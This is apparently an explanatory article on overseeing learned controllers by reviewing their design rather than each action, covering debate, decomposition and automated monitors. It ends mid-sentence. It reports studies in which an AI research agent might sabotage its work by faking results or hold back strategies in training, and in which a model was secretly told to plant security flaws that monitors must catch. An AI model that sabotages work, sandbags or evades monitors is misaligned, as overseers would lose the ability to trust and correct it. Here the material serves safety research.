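# Overseeing Learned Controllers by Reviewing Their Design Instead of Their Individual Actions

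## What does it mean to oversee a controller through its design?

A controller uses measurements to set what a machine or an industrial process does next. Overseeing a controller through its design, called design-time review, means examining, before the controller runs, what determines its commands: its code, the formula optimised in training, its permitted limits and the simulator in which it learned. Action-level oversight instead means judging the commands themselves, as they are issued or after they take effect. Design-time review matters most for learned controllers, which can issue more commands than people could review and whose rules no engineer worked out by hand.

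### The feedback loop

Controllers work in a loop. Sensors measure a physical system, which engineers call the plant. A rule turns the measurements into a command, actuators such as motors and valves carry it out, the plant responds, and the sensors measure again. IEEE's *Control Systems* gives the household thermostat as an example. According to Caltech's website for a control textbook, the designer wants the loop to be stable, meaning that bounded disturbances cause only bounded errors, and to behave as intended, for instance by responding quickly when the target changes.

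*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes the heating network of a research factory. Two gas-fired units, which also generate electricity, and a gas boiler supply hot water to the production machines and the building. One tank can store surplus heat for later. A second tank, the buffer, sits between the producers and consumers of heat, and the controller cannot command it directly. The water should reach 70 °C when production is running and 55 °C when only the building needs heat.

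Every 180 seconds the controller reads three temperatures from each tank, the demand for heat, the state of each device, the factory's other electricity use and current energy prices. It then picks one of three settings for each of the four devices it commands, which gives 81 possible combinations. The boiler and the two generating units can each be off or run at one of two temperature setpoints, and the storage tank can charge, discharge or idle. An industrial computer on site receives the chosen settings and operates the pumps and valves to carry them out.

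An engineer usually writes the rule at the centre of this loop. In industrial heating, the rule tends to combine switching thresholds with PID controllers, which correct the output according to the error's size, accumulation and rate of change. A learned rule comes from a search instead. Control engineers call either kind of rule the policy. The controller is the policy together with the software and hardware that run it.

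The policy that Lademann and colleagues discuss was trained by reinforcement learning. A program tries commands in a simulator of the network, receives a score for each result, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring commands more likely. A newer method uses a language model to write the policy. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write Python programs to control the hot rolling of steel slabs. In each round, the model drafted three strategies, picked one and coded it, then received a breakdown of the scores from eight simulated rolling jobs before trying again. Neither method derives the policy from the physics of the plant.

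### What a reviewer has on the desk

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give a compact form of the problem that such searches try to solve. The state of the plant, $x$, changes according to

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k),$$

where $u_k$ is the command at step $k$ and $w_k$ is a disturbance, such as a sudden draw of hot water. The policy sets $u_k = \pi(x_k, r_k)$, with $r_k$ the target. Designers want the $\pi$ that makes an objective $J$ as small as possible while $g(x_k, u_k) \le 0$ holds, which is the usual way to write down limits. Each letter has a document behind it. Policy code is $\pi$ in writing, the cost function is $J$, and the constraint set is $g$. The training environment is a substitute for $f$, since nobody has the real $f$ in a file. These four documents are the design artifacts.

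Policy code for the heating network would be a file that takes in temperatures, demand and prices and returns one of the 81 combinations. The reinforcement-learning policy isn't written this way, but the steel-rolling policies are. A reviewer reading the best of them can see that it starts to lengthen the pause between two passes, up to 40 seconds, once the slab is more than 25 kelvin too hot, and that it slows the rolls when the force exceeds 70% of a set limit. Policy code is the most direct of the artifacts because the reviewer reads the same text that runs.

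The cost function is used in training and never runs in the factory. For the heating network, it is a weighted sum of the money spent on electricity, gas and maintenance, plus penalties for missing the temperature target, switching devices on, stopping a generating unit too early and ending a training run prematurely. (Reinforcement learning normally uses a reward function, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.) The formula shapes behaviour by determining which habits the controller keeps after training, and these can be odd. The learned controller left one generating unit off permanently, although no term in the formula refers specifically to an idle unit. It also kept switching the storage tank between charging and discharging, so it made little use of the hours when energy prices were favourable. Lademann and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the weights in the formula,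 a discount factor that made later savings count for less than immediate ones, and the lack of forecasts among the controller's inputs.

The constraint set gives a reviewer a short list of numerical limits. The temperature in the middle of the buffer tank must stay between 45 and 85 °C in production mode, or between 40 and 85 °C when only the building needs heat, and a generating unit must run for at least three hours once it has started. Before the policy chooses, software removes any option that would break the three-hour rule. For the temperature limits, the site computer responds only after the buffer has left the allowed range, by handing control back to the old rule-based program until the temperature returns. A reviewer therefore needs to know how the system enforces each limit as well as its value.

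The training environment is the bulkiest item. It consists of a simulation model of the tanks, burners and local control logic, the record of how engineers fitted the model to measurements, and the range of conditions under which training took place. It determines which situations the policy has had a chance to learn about and how faithfully. Over a two-day check, the heating model's accumulated electricity and gas figures differed from the measured ones by 6% and 5%. Several fitted parameters had also run up against the ends of their allowed ranges, which suggests that something in the model or the measurements was still wrong. The controller's results differed a good deal between the simulator and the factory:

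| | Simulation, 90 days: rule-based | Simulation, 90 days: learned | Factory, 3 days: rule-based | Factory, 3 days: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |

The trial lasted only three days, and the two factory runs began from different tank temperatures. Still, a reviewer who saw only the simulated results would have expected the learned controller to hold the temperature better than the old one, but in the factory it did much worse.

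When the policy is a neural network, there is a fifth object, the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusted and that now turn measurements into commands. A reviewer can obtain the weights, but reading them is no use. Siboni and colleagues complain that an expert in steel rolling cannot look into a network and see why it chose a particular action. Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026) ban neural networks for this reason in *ControlHarbor*, a benchmark in which AI coding agents design controllers for 13 simulated plants. They want the agents to submit programs that an engineer can read, check and modify.

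Testing works on weights as well as on code. The ControlHarbor grader tests both by running the controller from many starting conditions that the designer never saw and counting the failures. If all $n$ runs succeed, the true failure rate is at most $1 - \delta^{1/n}$ with confidence $1 - \delta$. For 40 clean runs and 95% confidence, this is 7.2%. The bound applies only to conditions drawn in the same way as the test conditions. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a system controlled by a network is stable or safe without reading the network. They use a certificate, a function whose checked properties imply stability or safety. Training does not produce one by default. In their comparison of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list no intrinsic guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning, which learns by trial without a model of the plant.

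### Scalable oversight, debate and decomposition

An engineer may have only an afternoon to judge a policy that an AI system refined over hundreds of attempts. Research on scalable oversight looks for methods that let a weaker overseer, either a person or a less capable AI model, supervise a system whose work the overseer cannot fully check unaided. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits the problem to Amodei and colleagues, who asked in 2016 how people could supervise AI systems whose abilities exceed the evaluators' capacity to tell whether the output is correct. Much of the research uses the overseer's verdicts to train the stronger system, but they can also be used to decide whether to accept its work.

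Irving and colleagues proposed one such method, debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge decides between them. One debater might claim that the buffer tank never falls below 45 °C during production, while the other tries to describe a case where it does, such as a cold Monday morning. The judge does not have to find that case alone, because the second debater wins by finding it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge can only ask it questions. Consultancy is closer to what happens today when an engineer asks an AI assistant whether a design is sound.

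Decomposition splits a claim that is too hard to check into smaller claims that someone can check. Christiano and colleagues introduced its best-known form, iterated amplification, in 2018. It answers a hard question by combining answers to easier ones. The claim about the buffer tank might break into four: the boiler alone can meet the highest recorded demand, the temperature sensor is accurate to within a degree, the fallback program switches on when it should, and the program then heats the tank quickly enough. A heating engineer could check each of these with ordinary methods. Someone must also check that the four together imply the original claim. A missing claim is easy to overlook because all the listed ones may be true.

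### Before, during and after operation

Researchers sort human supervision of AI by when it happens, and Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use the terms ex-ante, in-flight and ex-post. Reviewing the heating network's cost function is ex-ante supervision, having a technician watch the temperatures and step in is in-flight, and reading the logs a week later is ex-post.

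Manheim and Homewood also distinguish control, which prevents failures by acting on the system, from oversight, which detects failures, repairs them or creates incentives to avoid them. In their scheme, a programmed temperature limit is control, and an audit of that limit before deployment is oversight. The audit can prevent a failure only if somebody can change the limit or refuse permission to run the system, so they hold that preventive oversight always needs control. Their example of a system too fast for people to supervise in operation is a car's fuel injection, where engineers rely entirely on limits set beforehand. They say this approach requires the engineers to have formalised all the relevant systems and every scenario in which the limits have to apply.

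*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) draws on older work by the human-factors researcher Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's job into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. As automation increases, monitoring becomes harder to do well, and the supervisor's useful work shifts to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. Baum and colleagues build on this to propose a form of oversight. Before an AI agent acts, a person sets rules, constraints and conditions for calling in a human, then revises them after inspecting what the agent did. Their running example is an AI secretary that handles email, and they present the method as a complement to live intervention.

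Definitions of human oversight differ on whether it includes design-time review. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines a human overseer as someone who can monitor operations and intervene, which implies a running system. A company that reviewed its controller's design and then left the controller unattended would not meet this definition. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that people should be involved during design but notes that the term usually refers to run time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes redesigning or retraining a system, which it calls "systemic oversight", as well as correcting single outputs in real time. The definition matters legally because Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems.

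Design-time review has a close parallel in software. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues, in a passage marked as opinion, that people who cannot judge every change an AI makes to a program can still judge the decisions and contracts behind the changes, because these are short, stable and far fewer. The heating network is similar, with a handful of documents to review and 480 decisions a day. However, a machine can check each software change against its contract, while nobody can check a single boiler command against a cost function in that way. The cost function was applied during training, and the benefit of a command may appear only hours later.

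### Two questions

Design-time review has to answer two separate questions. The first is whether people, with help from AI, can judge the design artifacts correctly. The second is what a correct judgement implies about the controller once it runs. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) writes $f$, $c$ and $J$ for a robot's true dynamics, constraints and cost, and $\bar{f}$, $\bar{c}$ and $\bar{J}$ for what the designers know of them in advance. Reviewers see only $\bar{f}$, $\bar{c}$ and $\bar{J}$. The first question is therefore how well people can judge these and the resulting policy, and the second is how far their conclusions hold for the real system, which follows $f$, $c$ and $J$. A reviewer of the heating network could have read the simulator's error figures correctly and still not have foreseen the missing degrees.

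The two questions belong to research communities that have mostly developed separately. Research on debate and decomposition has focused on questions with answers, where a judge must decide which answer to accept. Control engineers have concentrated on what follows from a model of the plant. Schoellig and colleagues look back on ten years of conference sessions on learning-based control, which included 182 papers. The recurring themes they name are learning methods, such as neural networks, and mathematical tools for stability and safety. How a reviewer should deal with a more capable designer was a less urgent question while people designed the controllers. In ControlHarbor, AI agents now write controllers within an hour, as programs of tens to hundreds of lines.

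## Why not judge each control action?

A controller that runs at 100 Hz issues 8.64 million commands a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them all would take 72,000 hours, a day's work for 9,000 people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewing a random 1% cuts this to 720 hours, or 90 people. But if the day contains a single fatal command, the sample has only a 1% chance of including it, and even then the reviewers find it after it has taken effect.

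Sampling works much better for errors that the policy makes repeatedly. Suppose the policy gets one command in 10,000 wrong, or 864 a day. The chance that a 1% sample misses all of them is $0.99^{864}$, about 0.02%, so a reviewer who can recognise the error will almost certainly see it on the first day.

The volume of decisions also depends on the plant. One person could review the heating network's 480 daily decisions in four hours, so volume alone isn't a sufficient argument against reviewing each action.

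### A command's value depends on what comes next

A reviewer with unlimited time would still have a problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The formula gives the expected total discounted reward if the controller takes $a$ once and follows the policy $\pi$ from then on. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that this value depends on the policy, so a command has no value independent of the policy that follows it.

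In a hypothetical example, a robot joint is turning at 1 radian per second towards a hard mechanical stop 1.4 radians away. The controller applies a quarter-second burst of torque, which doubles the speed and leaves the joint about 1 radian from the stop. The policy then brakes. A joint moving at speed $v$ and slowing at rate $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to come to rest. Coming to rest without a collision scores 1 after the burst and 0 without it, while a collision scores −100.

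| | Policy brakes hard (4 rad/s²) | Policy brakes gently (1 rad/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Burst | Needs 0.5 rad, stops in time: 1 | Needs 2 rad, hits the stop: −100 |
| No burst | Needs 0.125 rad, stops in time: 0 | Needs 0.5 rad, stops in time: 0 |

The burst is the right choice under one policy and a disaster under the other because a braking constant in the policy code differs. Someone reading the log up to the end of the burst would see the same measurements and torque in both cases.

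Single commands are even harder to judge. At 100 Hz the burst consists of 25 commands, each of which adds 0.04 radians per second. Under the gentle policy, the 15th command makes the collision unavoidable, but it looks just like the 14th.

A reviewer could try to avoid the problem by scoring each command as though good control followed it. The reviewer would then accept the burst under both policies and blame the gentle braking. This scoring is consistent, since the losses at each step add up to the total shortfall from good control. But the large loss appears only when even hard braking could no longer stop the joint, about 0.4 seconds after the burst ends. The score would help train the next version of the policy, but it would come too late to protect this joint.

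### When correction afterwards is good enough

In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the term "low-stakes" for settings where learning from mistakes afterwards is acceptable. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) builds on his definition. Let $\rho$ be the largest loss that a single decision can cause, and let $k$ be the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on new data. The setting is low-stakes if $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at stake. Given a perfect training objective, continued training can then limit the total loss over $T$ decisions, relative to a well-behaved system, to at most the order of $\rho k \sqrt{T}$. The loss per decision therefore shrinks towards zero, even if the total keeps growing. Overseers can judge a sample of commands and retrain the policy, so that it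 improves on average.

The heating network comes close to this condition. A wrong setting for three minutes wastes some gas, nightly retraining would make $k$ equal to 480, and the old rule-based program is available as a fallback. A 100 Hz controller retrained nightly has a $k$ of 8.64 million, so even if each command could do only a hundredth of a cent of damage, 864 dollars would be at risk before the first correction. If one command can wreck the machine, $\rho$ is the price of the machine and the bound is useless.

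Most learning algorithms with guarantees of this kind assume that every mistake is recoverable, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out. They replace the sum of losses with a product. If $\mu_t$ is the chance that step $t$ passes without catastrophe, the chance of getting through all $T$ steps is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t.$$

For a 100 Hz loop, a one-in-ten-million risk at each step leaves a 42% chance of getting through a single day.

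Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an algorithm must either consult a mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But they also find that if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a program could learn if there were no danger, an algorithm exists whose shortfall and rate of questions both approach zero as the time horizon grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic idea: the agent acts alone in states close to those it has already asked about, and asks for help elsewhere. This uses a reviewer's time far better than random sampling does.

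*The Oversight Game* studies a similar arrangement, where at each step an AI agent chooses whether to act or ask, and a person chooses whether to trust it or step in. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the agent learned to ask near the lava. The simulated human knew nothing about the task and picked at random among moves that avoided the lava, but this was enough to eliminate violations. However, the human in this model can change an action only if the agent asks.

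A fast plant can't wait for an engineer's answer. The heating network can hold its settings for a minute while an engineer thinks, but a joint moving at 2 radians per second towards a mechanical stop needs its next command in 10 milliseconds.

### A safety case built on debated actions

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular deployment. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. Two AI systems debate the agent's answers and actions, including whether a proposed step is the right one to take next. The verdicts train the agent before deployment and throughout it. The argument rests on four claims:

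1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do noticeably better with a different policy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit $\varepsilon$ during deployment.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this deployment.

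Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques can support a strong argument of this form. One of the larger gaps is that developers have no reliable way to show that a model explored its best strategies in training instead of holding some back.

The physical plant matters most for the fourth claim. To support this claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible. They then estimate $Z$, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome, and argue that the agent is unlikely to make that many errors in one run. They design the deployment to keep $Z$ high. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper, which must survive repeated debates before anyone uses it. Operators then reset the data centre so that errors don't accumulate from run to run.

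A 100 Hz controller with an error rate of one in a million would still issue about 8.6 bad commands a day. If a single command can do irreparable damage, such as releasing a load from a crane, $Z$ is 1 and the expected wait for the first disaster is under three hours.

Many fast loops can tolerate more errors, because 10 milliseconds of wrong torque barely changes the motion of a heavy arm. In the joint example, the collision became unavoidable only after 15 commands. Setting $Z$ at 15 and comparing it with 8.6 errors a day would not show that the arm is safe, however, because the errors of a learned policy tend to come in clusters. A policy that misjudges one state will probably misjudge the almost identical state 10 milliseconds later, and an error rate of one in a million allows a run of 15 errors every 42 hours. Operators also cannot reset a plant as they would a data centre, because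 a worn bearing or a cracked furnace lining carries over to the next day.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the last two claims fail in high-stakes settings. Continued training cannot keep the error rate low if the first error is already a disaster, and a high-stakes deployment by definition doesn't tolerate errors. They suggest holding the debate over candidate actions before the system takes one. This might make the claim about the error rate hold, but they expect it to help only partly with the claim about tolerating errors. A debate between language models could finish within the heating network's 180-second cycle but not within a 10-millisecond one.

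### Overseers that run at machine speed

Action-level oversight doesn't have to involve people. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method called Calibrated Collective Oversight, in which several automated overseers score every candidate action. The method needs a baseline action $a_0$ for each state, such as doing nothing or handing over to a person. Each overseer $i$ gives the candidate $a$ and the baseline a score $q_i$, and the penalty is the total difference:

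$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|.$$

The overseers don't have to agree on the best action. They only have to give noticeably different scores to a suspicious action and the baseline. The system then picks the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is the main agent's own estimate of how good the action is and $\lambda$ sets the level of caution. After each step the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the caution:

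$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the loss rate the operators will accept and $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. A harmful action raises $\lambda$ and a harmless one lowers it slightly.

The guarantee follows from adding up these adjustments. After $t+1$ steps, the average loss is exactly $\alpha + (\lambda_{t+1} - \lambda_0)/\eta(t+1)$. Above some level $\bar\lambda$, the penalty outweighs any advantage the agent sees in departing from the baseline, so the system always picks the baseline. Overman and Bayati assume that the baseline causes no loss, so $\lambda$ then falls again and can never exceed $\bar\lambda + \eta$. The average loss is therefore at most

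$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}.$$

This holds for any sequence of states, even one that an adversary chooses. It doesn't require good overseers, as long as every departure from the baseline gets some penalty. With poor overseers, the system performs worse because it has to be more cautious in all cases.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue, and the least thorough was the baseline. About half the time, the model had secret instructions to include a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten overseers, all running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing it with four random files from the project.

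| | Flawed patch selected | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target rate 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target rate 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its targets, although at the 5% target it kept only a small part of what the thorough patches could have added. The experimenters knew which patches were flawed, so they could supply the loss after every choice, but a plant operator may not learn of damage for weeks. A bounded delay adds only a term that fades with time, but $\lambda$ doesn't adjust for the damage until the operator learns of it.

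For a 100 Hz controller, a 5% target would permit 432,000 harmful commands a day. A stricter target helps, but the update rule lowers $\lambda$ after every harmless step. Unless the agent is harmless anyway, the system relaxes until losses return, so it finds the right level of caution by making mistakes. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is better suited to controlling long-run violation rates than to preventing extremely rare catastrophes.

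A harmless baseline is also hard to guarantee for a machine. A two-legged robot that does nothing in mid-stride falls over. Its safe fallback has to be a separate policy, and someone must establish before deployment that this policy works from every state in which the robot might need it.

### Training on debated actions

Hospital treatment is slow enough for someone to judge each action in detail. In *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, Sukovic and Radanovic (2024) used debate to train a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the policy picks one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A doctor who spent 30 seconds on each decision could review a day of one patient's treatment in three minutes.

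The training data came from the records of 18,585 patients, with 44 measurements or other details for each time step. In each debate, one agent argued for the dose that the new policy preferred and the other for the choice of a baseline policy. They took turns revealing facts about the patient, six in all. The judge, a small neural network, saw only these six facts and decided which dose they supported better. The policy then trained on a mixed reward,

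$$r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{patient}} + w\,r_{\text{debate}},$$

where $r_{\text{patient}}$ reflects survival and signs of organ failure and $w$ sets the weight of the debate.

The judge identified the preferred dose 65% of the time when given six random facts, and nearly 90% of the time when trained agents chose the facts. Sukovic and Radanovic then added an adversary that tried to mislead the judge. Accuracy fell to 38% if the agent presenting the evidence had trained without an opponent, but stayed at about 85% if it had trained through debate.

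These figures come from a fairly easy test, in which the "preferred" dose was the one the doctor had given and the alternative was random. The evaluation used past records, so the policy treated no patients. The judge also lacked 38 of the 44 facts, and debate tends to do well when the judge is missing information. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate can beat consultancy when it brings out evidence hidden from the judge, but earlier tests in mathematics, coding and logic found smaller gains. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that an extra turn of debate between language models helped a deliberately weakened judge, while preliminary experiments with the standard judge found no benefit.

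Here, debate over single actions produced a design artifact that still needs review. All the debates took place during training, and the finished policy prescribes doses without them. The verdicts affect the policy only through the reward function, so a reviewer would have to ask whether the judge's preferences were sound and whether $w$ had the right value. Sukovic and Radanovic found a trade-off between the policy's performance and how often the judge favoured its decisions.

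### Information that exists only at run time

The best objection to relying on design-time review is that some of the information reviewers need doesn't exist yet. Before deployment, nobody knows which sensor will fail or how fast the brakes will wear. In the heating network, only the factory trial showed how far the temperature would fall short.

A run-time overseer can also avoid the problem of judging a command without knowing the policy. Suppose a simple program monitors the robot joint and can brake at 4 radians per second squared. It compares the distance to the stop with its braking distance, $v^2/8$, and takes over before the two become equal. This works whether the policy would have braked hard or gently, because the program's own braking determines what happens after the takeover. Run-time safety filters use this idea, and at 100 Hz they can make about 40 checks in the 0.4 seconds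 after the burst, when a person would barely have time to react.

The two kinds of oversight can therefore work together. Engineers review the fallback, the limits and the takeover rule before deployment, and the running system supplies the speed and distance. People can check a sample of the logged commands for behaviors to remove from the next version of the policy. But the takeover rule is also part of the design, and it depends on the assumption that the joint can brake at 4 radians per second squared. If wear cuts the available braking to 2 radians per second squared, the joint needs $v^2/4$ to stop, and the program will take over too late.

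## How would debate and decomposition work on a controller's design?

Before the robot joint runs, someone has to check the claim that it can brake at 4 radians per second squared. A large design depends on hundreds of such claims, and debate and decomposition are ways to direct a reviewer's limited time to the doubtful ones. Most of what researchers know about these methods comes from proofs about which claims a weak judge can settle under which rules. Controllers are a hard case for this theory because their safety claims are usually that something never happens from any permitted starting state.

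### Recursive debate

The original proposal by Irving and colleagues combines debate with decomposition. A defender makes a claim and splits it into smaller claims that together would establish it. A challenger disputes one of these, the defender splits that one again, and they continue until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check. The judge's ruling on that claim decides the whole debate.

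Suppose the defender says that a simulated plant reaches 89.7 °C after a million time steps. The defender gives the plant's state at the halfway point, and the challenger says which half contains an error. They repeat this with the faulty half. After 20 rounds only one time step is left, which the judge can check with a calculator. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) uses this halving procedure in one of its proofs. A judge with a computer wouldn't need the debate in this example, because they could rerun the simulation. Debate becomes useful when the steps need human judgement, for instance on whether a heat-transfer figure is realistic.

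Irving and colleagues showed that a judge with limited time can settle problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone. But their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest challenger can always find the false part of a claim.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes described in 2020 what goes wrong without this assumption, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with an example about prime numbers. A dishonest defender claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The defender divides the possible factors into intervals and claims for each interval that it contains no factor.

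Both debaters can use a quick mathematical test to show that the number isn't prime, so at least one of these claims must be false. But to identify a false claim, the challenger would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. The challenger has to guess, will probably pick a true claim, and will then lose the debate even though the argument is flawed. Such an argument is obfuscated, meaning that everyone knows it contains a flaw but nobody can locate it. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments.

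### Doubly-efficient debate

One solution is to give up recursion. In doubly-efficient debate, the defender must write out the full argument in steps that a person could check. The challenger points to one step, and the judge reads only that step and whatever it directly depends on. If the argument has $T$ steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than $T$, and the number of human judgements stays the same regardless of $T$. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that the honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. A dishonest defender has to write down the false step, so the challenger can find it by reading the argument once.

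The theorem assumes that a complete argument of manageable length exists. For a program, the argument would be documentation of how and why every piece of the code works. The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict the judge's answers and that those answers are correct.

People's judgements vary, so a second theorem treats each one as random. It requires the final result to be fairly insensitive to them, meaning that if the probability of each answer shifts by at most $\varepsilon$, the probability of the final result shifts by at most $K\varepsilon$. An average over many survey answers easily meets this condition, but a test of whether the number of "yes" answers is odd does not, because one respondent can change the result. The number of human judgements grows with $K^2$, so the method saves work only if $K$ is well below $\sqrt{T}$. When a claim needs all $T$ judgements to be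 correct, $K$ is about $T$ and the method saves no work.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, brings recursion back but no longer asks the challenger to find the flaw. Each round has three steps:

1. The defender (the prover) splits the claim into parts.
2. The challenger (the estimator) gives probabilities for whether the parts are true.
3. The defender picks one part and says whether the challenger's probability for it is too high or too low. This part becomes the next claim.

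A human decides the last round. The defender earns rewards by showing that the challenger's probabilities contradict those from the previous round or disagree with the human's final judgement.

In the prime-number example with 1,000 intervals, the challenger can say that each interval has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the factor. This estimate is probably off by only a thousandth for whichever interval the defender picks, so the defender gains almost nothing and the challenger wins without finding the factor.

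The theorem has two halves. Let $d$ be the number of levels of splitting, and let $\rho$ measure how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. An honest defender of a good argument can expect a reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. A defender who answers correctly only a fraction $p$ of the time gets, on average, at most

$$\frac{p}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is an error that shrinks as the challenger spends more computing power. Training on these rewards therefore favours correct answers.

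The guarantee for honest defenders requires that they can answer every question that comes up and that the argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument $\rho$-stable if errors of probability at most $\varepsilon$ in each part can overturn the conclusion with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in an earlier definition.) Suppose we conclude that a drug works if most studies are favourable, and two-thirds are. To overturn the conclusion, a sixth of all studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so $\rho$ is 4.

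The limit on dishonest defenders holds even when an argument is unstable. Suppose a true claim depends on 100 parts, all of which must hold. A dishonest challenger says that exactly one part is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. This would make the claim false, but the challenger's probability for each part is off by only one percentage point, so the defender has almost no error to expose. If the claim is actually false because of one part that nobody can find, an honest challenger gives the same answer. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases and rejects both arguments. The operator may therefore reject a good controller because the argument for it is unstable, but instability doesn't help a bad controller get approved.

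The protocol also has practical limits. The bound on the challenger's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for a split into $q$ parts, which is 32,768 for five parts and over a billion for ten. The guarantee against dishonest defenders holds only on average over many questions, but the operator of a single furnace needs the right answer about that furnace.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) remove the averaging. In their protocol, the challenger can win at once by showing that the defender's split is too sensitive. Otherwise the challenger draws one part at random, with weights calculated from the structure of the argument. If the claim is false, each draw has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of selecting a false part, so one debate through $d$ levels exposes the error with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. They also prove that any protocol needs on the order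 of $\rho^d$ human judgements if it can use only the judgements themselves and not how people arrive at them.

Most safety arguments depend on every part being true. For a claim with $n$ such parts, $\rho$ equals $n$. A three-level argument with five essential parts at each split has 125 claims at the bottom. If exactly one is false, a random draw finds it with probability 1/125, which is no better than checking all 125.

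### An illustration: a vessel that must not overheat

In this invented example, an electric heater block warms the liquid in a vessel, and the liquid must never exceed 90 °C. The heater supplies 10 kW. The liquid stores 95 kJ for each kelvin of warming, and the block stores 5 kJ. Heat flows from the block into the liquid at 0.1 kW for each kelvin that the block is hotter. The simulator ignores heat lost to the room. A batch may start with the liquid between 20 and 80 °C and the block between 20 and 200 °C. The policy is one line of code that switches the heater off for the rest of the batch once the liquid reaches 85 °C.

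The defender claims that the liquid never exceeds 90 °C from any permitted start, and splits this into five parts:

| Part | Claim | How the judge can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Plant model | The real liquid never gets hotter than the simulated liquid | Measure the vessel |
| Control law | In the simulator, cutting the power up to 2 seconds after the liquid reaches 85 °C keeps it below 90 °C | Simulate any start the challenger names |
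| Actuator limits | The heater never exceeds 10 kW, and its relay always opens on command | Test the heater and relay |
| Code | The program sends the "off" command when the reading reaches 85 °C | Read the program |
| Timing | The power is off within 2 seconds of the liquid reaching 85 °C | Time it on the real hardware |

The challenger picks the control law, and the defender answers with a calculation. During heating, the block settles at 95 K hotter than the liquid, which warms by 0.1 K per second, so a 2-second delay adds 0.2 K. After the power goes off, the block and the liquid reach a common temperature. The block holds 5% of the total heat capacity, so the liquid rises by 5% of 95 K, or 4.75 K. The two rises total 4.95 K, and the liquid peaks at 89.95 °C.

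One part of this argument is the claim that the block is never more than 95 K hotter than the liquid when the power goes off. The challenger disputes this and names a starting state with the liquid at 80 °C and the block at 200 °C, which could happen if an operator refills the vessel while the block is still very hot. The judge runs the simulator from this state, and the liquid reaches 90.5 °C, so the defender loses.

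The judge doesn't need to understand thermal lag. The defender's claim has the form

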